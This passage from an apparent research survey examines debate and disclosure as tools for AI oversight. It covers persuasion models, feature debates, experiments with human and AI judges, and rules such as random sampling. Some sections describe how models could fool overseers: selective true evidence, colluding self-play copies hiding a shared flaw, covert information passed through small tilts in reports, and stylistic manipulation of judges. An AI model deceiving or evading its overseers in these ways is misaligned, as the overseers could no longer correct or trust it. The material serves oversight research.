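The order doesn't matter, because either debater can show the whole record at any time and bring the judge's estimate to 0.82. So the first debater never has to accept a lower estimate, nor the opponent a higher one. The judge must read each result correctly and do the arithmetic, but doesn't need to know how the debaters chose their evidence or what other evidence existed.

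This assumes that both sides hold the evidence. If the opponent had never seen the two failures, the judge would have ended at 0.99. The debaters' interests must also conflict, so that any error hurts one of them enough that they correct it. Finally, there can be no limit on how much either side shows, because a judge who ran out of time after the second step would have stopped at 0.19.

Opponents can still help when each holds only part of the evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 1998 result by Hyun Song Shin in which two opposed senders each receive their own independent signal. Together they always give the receiver more information than seeing one such signal directly would.

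### Competing over the choice of test

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor gets 60% of defendants convicted, though only 30% are guilty, by choosing which investigation to run. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence attorney who can also order tests. In the only equilibrium, the tests fully reveal whether the defendant is guilty, so the judge always rules correctly.

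Suppose the reports leave the judge at a 0.5 probability of guilt, which is just enough to convict. The defence attorney can order a further test that clears some innocent defendants, and loses nothing if it goes badly, because the judge was going to convict anyway. If the reports leave the judge at 0.2, the judge will acquit, so the prosecutor can likewise order a further test with nothing to lose. Neither attorney can take back what the other has revealed, so at least one of them can gain from further testing unless the judge is already certain.

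For opposing attorneys to bring out what one side omits, tests must be free, and either side must be able to order any test. The attorneys must not know the answer when they choose which tests to order. The judge must also be able to take in every report, so that neither side can hide a damaging one among useless ones.

Opposed interests alone do not ensure that advocates bring out what the other side omits. If each attorney's payoff were linear in the judge's probability of guilt, a further test would on average leave both payoffs unchanged, so any amount of disclosure, including none, could be an equilibrium. Likewise, two opposing models rewarded in proportion to the overseer's stated probability have no reason to design revealing tests, even though the same reward usefully removes a single model's reason to design misleading ones. A debater who already holds a favourable result would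 still gain by showing it.

Competition can reduce the information available. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two drug companies each decide whether to reveal how well their drug works for individual patients. Each drug works well for one patient in five. Half of patients always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy it only if it has more than a 50% chance of working well.

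| | Rival reveals nothing | Rival reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company reveals nothing | sells to 25% of patients | sells to 40% |
| Company reveals | sells to 20% | sells to 34% |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does, so patients learn nothing. If the two companies had colluded, both would have revealed their results. The problem disappears if each company can also publish results about the other's drug, because each would choose to do so.

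Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition can never produce less information than collusion, whatever the senders want, if and only if each sender could alone bring about any possible outcome more informative than what the others have revealed. Two coding agents that compete for approval but can test only their own code are like the drug companies. Letting each test the other's code would make them more like the attorneys.

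Their proof assumes that senders act at the same time, but debaters take turns. A sender may withhold a fact it would otherwise reveal if it expects that to provoke further revelations. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), a receiver can also be worse off with more senders when disclosure is costly, because each sender discloses less when it expects others to disclose. Competition does have some laboratory support. In an experiment by Wu and Ye, whose paper is also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, two competing senders who took turns revealed more in total than a single sender did.

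### When each side gets only a few arguments

If the two debaters in the code example can show only two results each, one shows two passes, the other shows two failures, and a face-value judge ends at 0.11 instead of 0.82. A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, so the two failures outweigh the two passes, and the limit keeps the other six passes from being shown. A selection-aware judge who knows that there were ten checks would say 0.21. That is the right average over all the records that could have led to this exchange, but the judge cannot tell a record with eight passes from one with only two.

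Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, ask what rules a listener should set for a debate that is too short to present all the evidence. In their example, a decision depends on five aspects, each of which favours one of two debaters. The right decision is for the debater favoured by at least three. Both debaters know whom each aspect favours. The listener does not, and has time for only two arguments.

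If only one debater speaks, the listener could divide the aspects into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and accept the case only if the speaker shows two favourable aspects from the same group. Any speaker with at least three favourable aspects can do this. The listener wrongly accepts the case when the speaker has exactly two favourable aspects and both are in the same group, which happens in four of the 32 possible states.

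A debate with one argument from each side can do better. The first debater names a favourable aspect and wins unless the opponent can give one of these replies:

| First debater names aspect | Replies that defeat it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

This rule fails in only three states. The first debater wrongly wins when the only aspects in their favor are 1 and 2 or 3 and 4, and wrongly loses when they are 1, 3 and 5. If all 32 states are equally likely, the listener is right 91% of the time. A listener who took the arguments at face value would usually see one point for each side, toss a coin, and be right 53% of the time overall.

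Under this rule, an opponent can defeat an argument from aspect 1, but not one from aspect 3, by showing that aspect 2 favours them, even though the aspects are equally important and unconnected. The reply fails against aspect 3 because, by not citing aspect 4, the opponent in effect admits that it favours the first debater. In this example, under every rule that minimises errors, the strength of an argument depends on what it answers.

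People seem to judge arguments in a similar way. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's experiments, people found a fact about Bangkok better answered by a fact about Manila than by a fact about a less similar city. But to use such a rule deliberately, an overseer must announce it in advance and know the full list of aspects.

### Feature debates

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, work out what happens when the judge makes no such inferences. They describe the world as a list of features, each with a value from 0 to 1. The question is a function f of those features, also with a value from 0 to 1. A "feature debate" works like this:

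1. Two debaters, who know every feature, each give an answer, a₁ and a₂.
2. They take turns revealing true features, one each per round, for N rounds.
3. The judge starts with correct prior probabilities, updates on the revealed features and ends with an expected value for f, written f̂.
4. The first debater scores |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the second scores the negative of this.

The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. Kovařík and Carey do not consider lies, because the opponent could point out a false claim and the judge could check it.

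If f depends on at most N features, the debate gives the right answer, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone and the opponent can't stop them. With one more relevant feature, the error can reach the maximum of 1, and for some questions it averages 0.5 over all possible worlds.

A lamp with two switches shows how the average error arises. The lamp is on (f = 1) if an odd number of switches are up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Suppose switch 1 is up, switch 2 is down, and the debate has one round. A truthful debater answers 1 and reveals switch 1. The opponent answers 0.5 and reveals the colour of the lampshade. The judge still thinks switch 2 is equally likely to be up or down, so f̂ is 0.5. The truthful debater scores −0.5 and loses. Both debaters therefore do best by answering 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 whether the lamp is on or off. A second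 round would let the truthful debater reveal both switches and win. With 20 switches, the judge's estimate would still be 0.5 after seeing 19 of them.

The judge can also be confident in the wrong answer partway through a debate. Suppose there are three switches, each up only 1% of the time, and all three are up. As the debaters reveal them one by one, the judge's probability that the lamp is on goes from 0.03 to 0.98, then to 0.01, then to 1.

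The worst case can be illustrated by a two-round debate about whether a machine works, where the machine needs all three of its parts to work and they all do. The truthful debater can show only two working parts, while the opponent shows irrelevant facts. If the judge thinks an unseen part has a 1% chance of working, the judge's estimate f̂ is 0.01 and the error is 0.99. Kovařík and Carey get an error of exactly 1 by using features that can take any value from 0 to 1. In their example, the true answer is 1 only if every relevant feature equals exactly 1, and the judge assigns zero probability to that for any feature still unseen.

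These failures depend on how the judge treats selection. In a footnote, Kovařík and Carey say that their judge updates as if the arguments had arisen independently, ignoring that debaters may have chosen them strategically. This face-value updating causes the whole error in the machine example. A single broken part would settle the question, so an opponent who knew of one would show it. If the opponent presents irrelevant facts instead, a selection-aware judge can conclude that every part works, however many parts the machine has.

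The same reasoning helps less with the lamp. Suppose the debaters must answer "on" or "off", and the "on" debater reveals that switch 1 is up. If switch 2 were up too, the opponent could win by saying so. If the opponent talks about the lampshade instead, a judge who accounts for how debaters select evidence can infer that switch 2 is down. But if three switches remained unseen, no single reply could settle the question, and the judge could infer nothing from the opponent's failure to mention one.

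Debaters can also use up each other's time. If one reveals an alarming fact, such as a failed test, the other must use a turn to explain that the test machine was faulty. Kovařík and Carey show that the honest side can need many turns to answer a single distraction. They also suggest a warning sign that an overseer can measure without knowing the right answer. If changing who speaks last would move the judge's final belief by some amount, optimal debaters may give an answer that is wrong by at least half that amount.

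They expect debate to work better when debaters can make broad claims that commit them to something, as in the prime-counting example. An opponent can then attack the claim at its weakest point instead of revealing the world one feature at a time.

### Opponents who must pay to search

The debaters discussed so far either had the evidence from the start or could get it without effort. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026), a plaintiff and a defendant must each spend effort to find evidence, which they can hide but not forge. In the paper's numerical example, there is always a clue to find, which points the right way 70% of the time, and in half of cases there is also conclusive proof. A plaintiff who finds a favourable clue and unfavourable proof shows only the clue, and the defendant can respond with the proof only after finding it too.

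The defendant can also respond through cross-examination, in which the defendant's lawyer questions the plaintiff to suggest that the plaintiff withheld something. The questioning is an imperfect test of whether the plaintiff did. The lawyer chooses questions that make the plaintiff fail as often as possible while keeping a failure just convincing enough to change the decision. In redirect examination, the plaintiff's lawyer then asks further questions to repair the damage.

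| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest plaintiff fails | Plaintiff who withheld proof fails | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 86% | 50% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 84% | 41% | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |

Cross-examination alone catches most plaintiffs who withhold proof, but it makes decisions worse, even though the arbitrator is an ideal Bayesian who knows what both lawyers are trying to do. This result depends on the assumption that searching for proof takes effort. A defendant who can win by casting doubt has less need to find proof, and a plaintiff who may fail the questioning even when honest has less to gain from searching. If both sides had searched as hard as before, cross-examination would have left the error rate unchanged, replacing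 some wrongful wins for the plaintiff with wrongful wins for the defendant.

Redirect examination helps because it limits how far the cross-examiner can push a misleading line of questioning. Fluet and Lanzi show that redirect has the same effect as letting a neutral arbitrator ask the questions. But with another type of questioning that more often makes honest plaintiffs look dishonest, 76.0% of decisions are right even with redirect, slightly fewer than with no questioning.

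An AI debater with limited computing power faces a similar choice between looking for a missing test result and merely suggesting that one exists. If training rewards both equally, it will favour whichever takes less computation. Letting the other debater answer the accusation reduces this problem, which would disappear if searching required no computation.

Cost can also be a reason to use advocates. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 1999 result by Dewatripont and Tirole that, when an employer cannot observe how hard people search for evidence, hiring two opposed advocates produces more information, or costs less, than hiring one unbiased investigator.

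### Two copies of one model

Irving and colleagues propose to train debaters by self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself. The reward for winning can't bring out a point that neither copy has identified.

Suppose 20% of answers contain a serious flaw that the first debater leaves out, and the opponent has a 50% chance of finding it. If the opponent raises no objection, the probability of a flaw falls from 20% to 11%. If ten opponents with independent 50% chances all raised no objection, it would fall to about 0.02%. But if the ten are copies that all miss the same half of flaws, it would fall only to 11%. A judge who treats the copies as independent would be almost certain that the answer is sound.

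Copies may also have a shared interest in leaving something out. Gentzkow and Kamenica extend their trial example to a confessed terrorist, where the court must decide whether interrogators got the confession legally or through torture. The prosecutor and defence attorney want opposite verdicts, but both want to keep terrorist organisations from learning about interrogation methods. If this shared concern is weak, they reveal everything, as before. If it is stronger, the judge may never learn for certain how the confession was obtained. At one intermediate strength of the concern, the attorneys can settle on revealing so little that the judge is right only 75% of the time.

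Another of their examples more closely resembles two models defending rival answers. Two firms advertise competing products, and either both products are good, both are bad, or only the second firm's is good. Competition always reveals whether the second product is better. If it isn't, the buyer may still not know whether both are good or both are bad, because on that question the firms want the buyer to believe the same thing. Likewise, a debate between two copies of a model could expose every difference between their answers without revealing a flaw the answers share.

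Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters may collude when their rewards are not strictly opposed, for example if both are rewarded when both answers look good. Standard debate avoids this by making the rewards add up to zero, but that covers only the reward for the debate. If the debaters were copies of the same model and both cared about something else, such as hiding a fault they share, neither would lose by staying silent about it.

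Using a different model as the opponent would help if it detected flaws that the first model missed. The overseer could test this by planting known flaws and counting how many both models miss. A low count would be little evidence about how well the models detect kinds of flaws that nobody has thought of.

### True arguments and beliefs beyond the verdict

Even when a debate reaches the right verdict, the debaters can choose which true arguments to make for it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins, but the evidence that debater picks also suggests that neglected maintenance is the cause. The judge was not asked to decide the cause.

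Suppose the bridge has ten defects from poor maintenance and ten from poor design, and the debater arguing that it is unsafe lists only five of the maintenance defects. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but may also blame the maintenance crew alone. The opponent would hurt its own case by pointing out the design defects. Milgrom and Roberts's argument therefore fails for the second question, because neither debater gains from making the whole truth known.

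Holland and colleagues measure the problem using a version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate. One debater reports a probability at each step of a long computation, and the other can challenge any report that is too far off. The protocol allows small errors because even honest debaters can only estimate these probabilities. A debater can tilt its reports within that tolerance to convey information about a hidden question and still win.

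A larger tilt lets the debater convey more information per round but is easier to challenge, so the debater is more likely to lose. A tilt below a certain size has almost no effect on the outcome, but the information it conveys adds up over the rounds. Holland and colleagues prove that this total grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the tilt, until little remains to convey.

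With the theorem's constants, a safe tilt is at most about 0.04 percentage points per report, so conveying much information would take something like a million rounds. The formal result is therefore about very long computations, while the bridge example needs only one short list of defects.

Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent should also be able to challenge a persistent drift. If a debater's reports over a window of recent rounds are off in the same direction on average, the judge can rule against the debater even if no single report was bad enough to challenge. The smallest drift this catches shrinks with the square root of the window's length, so a window of 100 rounds catches drifts a tenth the size of those caught in a single round. In their theorem, a debater with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time if its reports have no drift, and less than 1% of the time if their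 drift is above this threshold.

A longer window gives the judge more reports to check, and tilts below the limit still get through. The check tests for inaccurate reports, so it would reveal nothing wrong in the bridge debate, where all five defects are real.

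## How human and AI judges have performed in oversight experiments

Researchers often study how real judges handle opposing advocates by giving the advocates a text that the judge cannot see. They compare debate, in which two advocates defend opposing answers, with consultancy, in which a single advocate defends an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. If the advocate can quote the text but not alter it, consultancy comes close to directly testing how judges handle evidence selected to favor one side.

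### Quotes from a hidden story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science fiction stories, which judges could not answer from general knowledge. The judge saw a question and two possible answers, one of them correct. In a debate, two people who had read the story each defended one answer. In a consultancy, one person defended an answer the researchers picked at random. Debaters and consultants could write whatever they liked, but the software highlighted exact quotes so the judge knew they were real. The quotes in one round could cover at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge could ask questions, gave each answer a probability every round, and decided when to stop.

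Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers estimated that nobody could do much better than 92.5% because some questions were ambiguous. When a consultant defended the wrong answer, judges believed it 40% of the time.

Judges did worse in consultancies than in debates even though they saw more of the story's text, on average 5.8% by the end of a session compared with 3.5% in debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater needs fewer quotes because a claim becomes more credible when an opponent who knows the story fails to refute it.

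They also looked for the causes of wrong verdicts. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which suggests that the consultants withheld evidence more than they buried it. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence (46% of wrong verdicts). In 25% of wrong debate verdicts, some of which also had the first problem, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

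The 74% reflects lying as well as selection, because only the quotes had to be true. In feedback sessions, participants noted that a dishonest consultant could answer a request for opposing evidence by saying the story contained none. They advised judges to ask for longer versions of a quote, or for passages from parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned, even parts picked at random.

GPT-4 was a much weaker advocate than the human participants, most of whom were competitive debaters. Human judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the consultancies, they did better when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). We can therefore learn little about selection from a consultancy experiment if the advocate is bad at selecting evidence.

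### More persuasive AI advocates

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the design with stronger AI advocates. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model without access to the story picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Software compared every quote with the story and marked whether it was exact. As a baseline, some judges saw only the question and the two answers.

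| Advocates and judges | Question only | One advocate | Two opposing advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges learned something even from a single advocate who was wrong half the time. The AI judge gained little from one advocate but a lot from two. It would have scored 92.5% if it could have read the story.

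Picking the most persuasive of many arguments made both debaters and consultants more persuasive, but the AI judge became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. The selection helped debaters with the right answer more than those with the wrong answer, while in consultancy it helped those with the wrong answer more. The consultancy result is relevant to RLHF, where there is also no opponent to reply.

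Adding judges did not make up for the lack of an opponent in consultancy. When several runs of the AI judge voted on the same transcript, accuracy rose by four percentage points in debate and fell by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting removes random errors, but in consultancy every run had read the same one-sided argument. Pooling human verdicts did improve accuracy in consultancy, but those judges had talked to different consultants, some of whom had defended the opposite answer.

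The human judges in this experiment made the same kind of mistake as those in the earlier one. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to extract key evidence. According to Khan and colleagues, questioning often did not help because a judge who sees no contrary evidence can hardly tell an honest consultant who has none from a dishonest one who is hiding it. The same problem arises in Dye's model of disclosure.

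Suppose a consultant can find a convincing quote 90% of the time when defending the right answer and 50% of the time when defending the wrong one. A judge who starts at even odds and sees a convincing quote should put the probability that the consultant is right at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5) = 64%. If the consultant offers only weak quotes, the probability is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 17%. The lack of a convincing quote would therefore be strong evidence against the consultant's answer, but to use it the judge needs to know both rates, which depend on a story the judge has not read.

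### Quotes without arguments

In a smaller test, Khan and colleagues had the AI judge decide from quotes alone, from arguments alone, or from both. In both debate and consultancy, accuracy was highest with quotes alone and lowest with arguments alone. Consultancy with quotes alone is the purest test of selection of these experiments, because the judge sees only true excerpts chosen by one interested party. The AI judge did better in this condition than when the same consultant could add its own prose, so the prose caused much of the damage in ordinary consultancy.

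The result may not hold for other kinds of evidence. The researchers used only questions on which every careful reader had rejected the wrong answer, so the stories probably contained few strong quotes in its favour. A story of about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) also limits how many quotes an advocate can choose from. A coding agent that can run thousands of tests has far more to choose from, like the senders in the urn game who could pick from 50 balls. Other research in 2026 found that true fragments alone can lead AI readers to false conclusions.

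### Judges who can compare the model with their own view

Judges who have not read a story start with almost no opinion about it, whereas real overseers often know something about the subject and may also know that the model is usually right. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak AI judges on a wide range of tasks. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate in those tests did not consistently beat a judge who simply answered the question, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. They also cite a 2026 result by Elasky and colleagues that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at classifying answers.

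Kenton and colleagues also tested "open consultancy", in which the AI consultant chooses which answer to defend. This baseline is harder to beat because a capable model will usually choose correctly. According to Recchia and colleagues, the comparable form of debate had no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy. Debate helped when the model had chosen the wrong answer and hurt when it had chosen the right one. In 2025 they knew of no published test in which an oversight scheme with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model as the consultant. The ten-point gaps in the table come from experiments that make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time.

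Their own experiments used a model that was right 75% of the time, though participants knew only that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and could talk to the model before deciding. They were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every answer the model gave. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly change overall accuracy, but it helped on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main tests.

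In the second experiment, 106 people read the model's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Their final answers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if the model had also suggested what to check. Ten people who researched the questions online without seeing the model's answers also scored 73%.

People grew more confident in the model's answers as they researched them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. They suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. In one question, two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral differed by a single word, but the model's answer also explained the words they had in common. Confirming those explanations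 would not help determine which translation was right. Overseers in this experiment may have selected the evidence themselves, and an honest model would not prevent that.

They also reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people assisted by a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering what they knew and otherwise accepting the model's answer, a strategy that stops working once the model knows everything they know. Alternatively, harder questions may have led to longer conversations.

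### Contested claims and false beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, first alone and then after three rounds with GPT-4o acting as either one consultant or two debaters. The AI advocates cited the reference sources they had but also wrote their own arguments, and the judges had prior knowledge, so the experiment mixes the effects of evidence selection with those of persuasion.

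Carro and colleagues ran a similar comparison on little-known scientific and technological developments, with 507 people across all conditions and Claude Opus 4.5 as the advocate. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. An advocate on the false side had to keep to a false account, for example that supersonic airliners never existed, so the experiment concerns false claims more than the selective use of true ones.

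| Judges | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| People, scientific and technical topics (Carro and colleagues) | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, same topics (Carro and colleagues) | 84% → 77% | 85% → 79% |
| GPT-5.2, same topics (Carro and colleagues) | not tested | 85% → 90% |

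A rational judge who knows that a consultant is wrong half the time should not become less accurate on average by listening. Yet accuracy fell by about eight points for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 63% to 56% for people with mainstream views about COVID-19.

Rahman and colleagues give more detailed figures that show how this happened. Judges switched to the right answer 75% of the time when a consultant correctly disagreed with them, and gave up a right answer 51% of the time when a consultant wrongly disagreed. Including cases where the two agreed from the start, judges sided with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but were far too willing to accept the bad ones.

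Debate helped people in both experiments. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. Sceptical judges improved by seven points with debate and five with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Claude Sonnet 4 got worse by an amount that was not quite significant, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72% to 48%. Comparisons with human judges need care because the humans started at 41%, partly by design, and had much more room to improve. Even after a debate, they were less accurate than GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4 had been before it.

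In some conditions, Carro and colleagues instructed the AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Under this instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. The difference between the two models suggests that one AI judge's results do not reliably predict another's. A belief held on instruction also may not resemble a person's conviction.

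Groups of AI judges also discussed a debate before giving final answers. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a copy in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for a copy in the majority. Discussion among seven copies did not improve accuracy, but discussion among seven judges from different models raised it from 58% to 64%. Groups of people taking a simple vote were right 63% of the time after a debate, compared with 43% before it.

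### Changing the style and keeping the evidence

Advocates can also influence a judge by how they present evidence that both sides have. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with debates about four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both could use anything in the story but were told not to invent facts.

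The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches in one of four ways: they added jargon, used fallacious reasoning, made the speech longer, or repeated early information to fix it in the judge's mind (anchoring). They sometimes rewrote the correct side's speeches and sometimes the incorrect side's, to separate the effect of style from the effect of truth.

Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. The changes moved verdicts toward the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

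This experiment held most of the evidence fixed, so it mainly tested framing, although the longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason and the anchoring versions changed where information appeared. Each side's opening speech also selected facts that favoured its case, but the openings were the same in every version of a story, so the experiment did not measure the effect of that selection.

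Liu and colleagues first showed the debates to six AI judges and kept a rewritten version only if it moved at least one judge toward the manipulated side and none away from it. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate for versions that had already swayed an AI judge, and ordinary jargon or padding might have a smaller effect. But this filtering is realistic for a model trained on an AI judge's approval, because such training also reinforces whatever persuades that judge.

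Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the manipulation may have helped them resist it, or people who already disbelieved a speaker may have found it easier to call that speaker biased. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed for each story, with two stories in each order, so the stories themselves could explain the difference. The two accuracy figures average 52%, close to guessing, even though both sides had the whole story and a chance to reply.

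### When a few checks make things worse

In 2026 a researcher tried to help judges by allowing some fact-checking in debates about three fictional worlds. The debaters were two copies of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and both had a description of the world. The judge had no description but could submit a few statements from the debate to another copy of the model, which had the description and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table gives the share of 318 debates that the dishonest side won.

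| Checks allowed | Judge with 70 billion parameters | Judge with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in a subset of 39 debates. With only a few checks, both judges did worse than with none. The larger judge got some debates right without checks but wrong with them, and about 60% of these reversals happened because the checking model rejected a true or nearly true statement from the honest side. In one debate, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, and the checking model answered "no".

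About 80% of the smaller judge's reversals instead happened because it checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side, received a "yes", and concluded that the dishonest side had the better case. The judge chose poorly what to check and then took the result at face value, which resembles what Recchia and colleagues suspect people do when they research online.

The first pattern comes from a fault in the checking model and could disappear with a better one. The debates were easy, since the larger judge was right 98% of the time without knowing anything about the worlds. The dishonest debaters were probably not very skilled, so the experiment does not show how much checking would help against better ones. Some of the smaller differences for the smaller judge could be due to chance.

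### What judges infer from missing evidence

None of these experiments directly measures whether judges draw the right conclusion from what an advocate leaves out. A judge who accepts a wrong answer in a consultancy may have believed a lie, given too much weight to a true quote, or failed to wonder why better quotes were missing. Researchers could separate these causes by showing judges the same quotes with different accounts of how they were chosen. In the laboratory disclosure games, experimenters could calculate the correct belief from the known odds. In these experiments, researchers cannot calculate a correct belief to compare with the judges' beliefs, because nobody knows how often a wrong answer about a story has a convincing quote to support it.

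Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. Judges in human consultancies averaged −1.24, or about −1.1 without the penalty. If they had always said 74%, which was their actual accuracy, they would have averaged −0.83. They were so overconfident when wrong that their probabilities scored worse than saying 50% every time.

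Selection neglect would produce this kind of overconfidence, but so would believing a consultant's lies. In debates with human advocates, judges tended to be underconfident except when they were nearly certain. Rahman and colleagues found a similar gap between consultancy and debate using the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a judge's probabilities, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

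In the story experiments, the easiest of the four requirements for a rational overseer was knowing how the sender chose the evidence, because the rules made clear that a consultant would defend the assigned answer whether or not it was true. An overseer of a deployed model usually knows less about the model's aims. Judges made several kinds of mistakes when updating on content, including giving too much weight to jargon, long speeches and, in the smaller Llama judge's case, irrelevant facts. No experiment tested the calculation separately, but the poor scores for confidence suggest that even judges who often pick the right answer have trouble turning evidence into probabilities.

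Judges were least able to meet the requirement of knowing what evidence could have existed, because they had not read the story. Debate gives this job to an opposing debater who has read it, so the judge depends on how well that debater searches. In 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotes. Often the story contained a passage that would have settled the question, but neither debater showed it to the judge.

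## Rules that ask less of the overseer

If the judges in those experiments could have opened the story at random pages, their verdicts would have depended less on which quotes the debaters picked. Developers can make several similar changes to the rules of oversight. The four requirements for a rational overseer still apply, but some of them fall to whoever writes the rules, who can work on them before the model presents anything.

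### Taking the choice away from the model

With a complete log, an overseer doesn't need to know how the model chooses what to show. In the code example, if a separate system records eight passes and two failures across all ten checks, the overseer can calculate a 0.82 probability that the code is sound. But the log can't include checks that the model avoided running, and it gives the overseer more to read and a longer calculation. Even with complete records, the auditors that Shenoy and colleagues tested usually failed to identify the sabotage fully.

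Developers can instead require a fixed list of disclosures. Whoever writes the list works out in advance what evidence could exist, so an overseer who has never heard of a memory test will still notice that its result is missing. But every piece of work gets the same list, however unusual the work is. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, illustrate this drawback with data on about 1,500 homes in and around Minneapolis. They simulated a reader who could see up to ten facts about each home. When an algorithm picked the facts separately for each home, the reader's loss was less than half what it was with a fixed set. However, that algorithm was designed to inform the reader, and a model optimizing for approval would instead pick facts that make approval more likely.

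An overseer who samples the checks at random can read fewer of them without letting the model choose which ones. If the overseer picks three of the ten checks at random and all three passed, taking the results at face value is correct, and the probability that the code is sound is 0.85. The probability is only 0.51 if the model picks the three.

Sampling works well for common problems but badly for rare ones. In the battery example, nine of the 60 tests ended in overheating. An overseer who looked at five tests at random would see at least one of the nine 57% of the time, and looking at ten would raise that to 83%. But if a 4,000-line log has a single failing check, a random sample of 100 lines will include it only 2.5% of the time. As with random sampling in debate, the overseer also needs a full list that the model cannot shorten.

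### Checking one claim at random

Random checks can also limit what a model gains from false claims about items the overseer never checks. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who knows several facts and a listener who has time to check only one. The speaker always wants the listener to accept a request, but the listener wants to accept only if the facts justify it.

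Suppose code can be secure or not, fast or not, and documented or not, with all eight combinations equally likely. The overseer should accept it if it has at least two of these qualities.

| Rule for accepting the code | Expected errors over the eight cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model proves any one quality | 3 | 37.5% |
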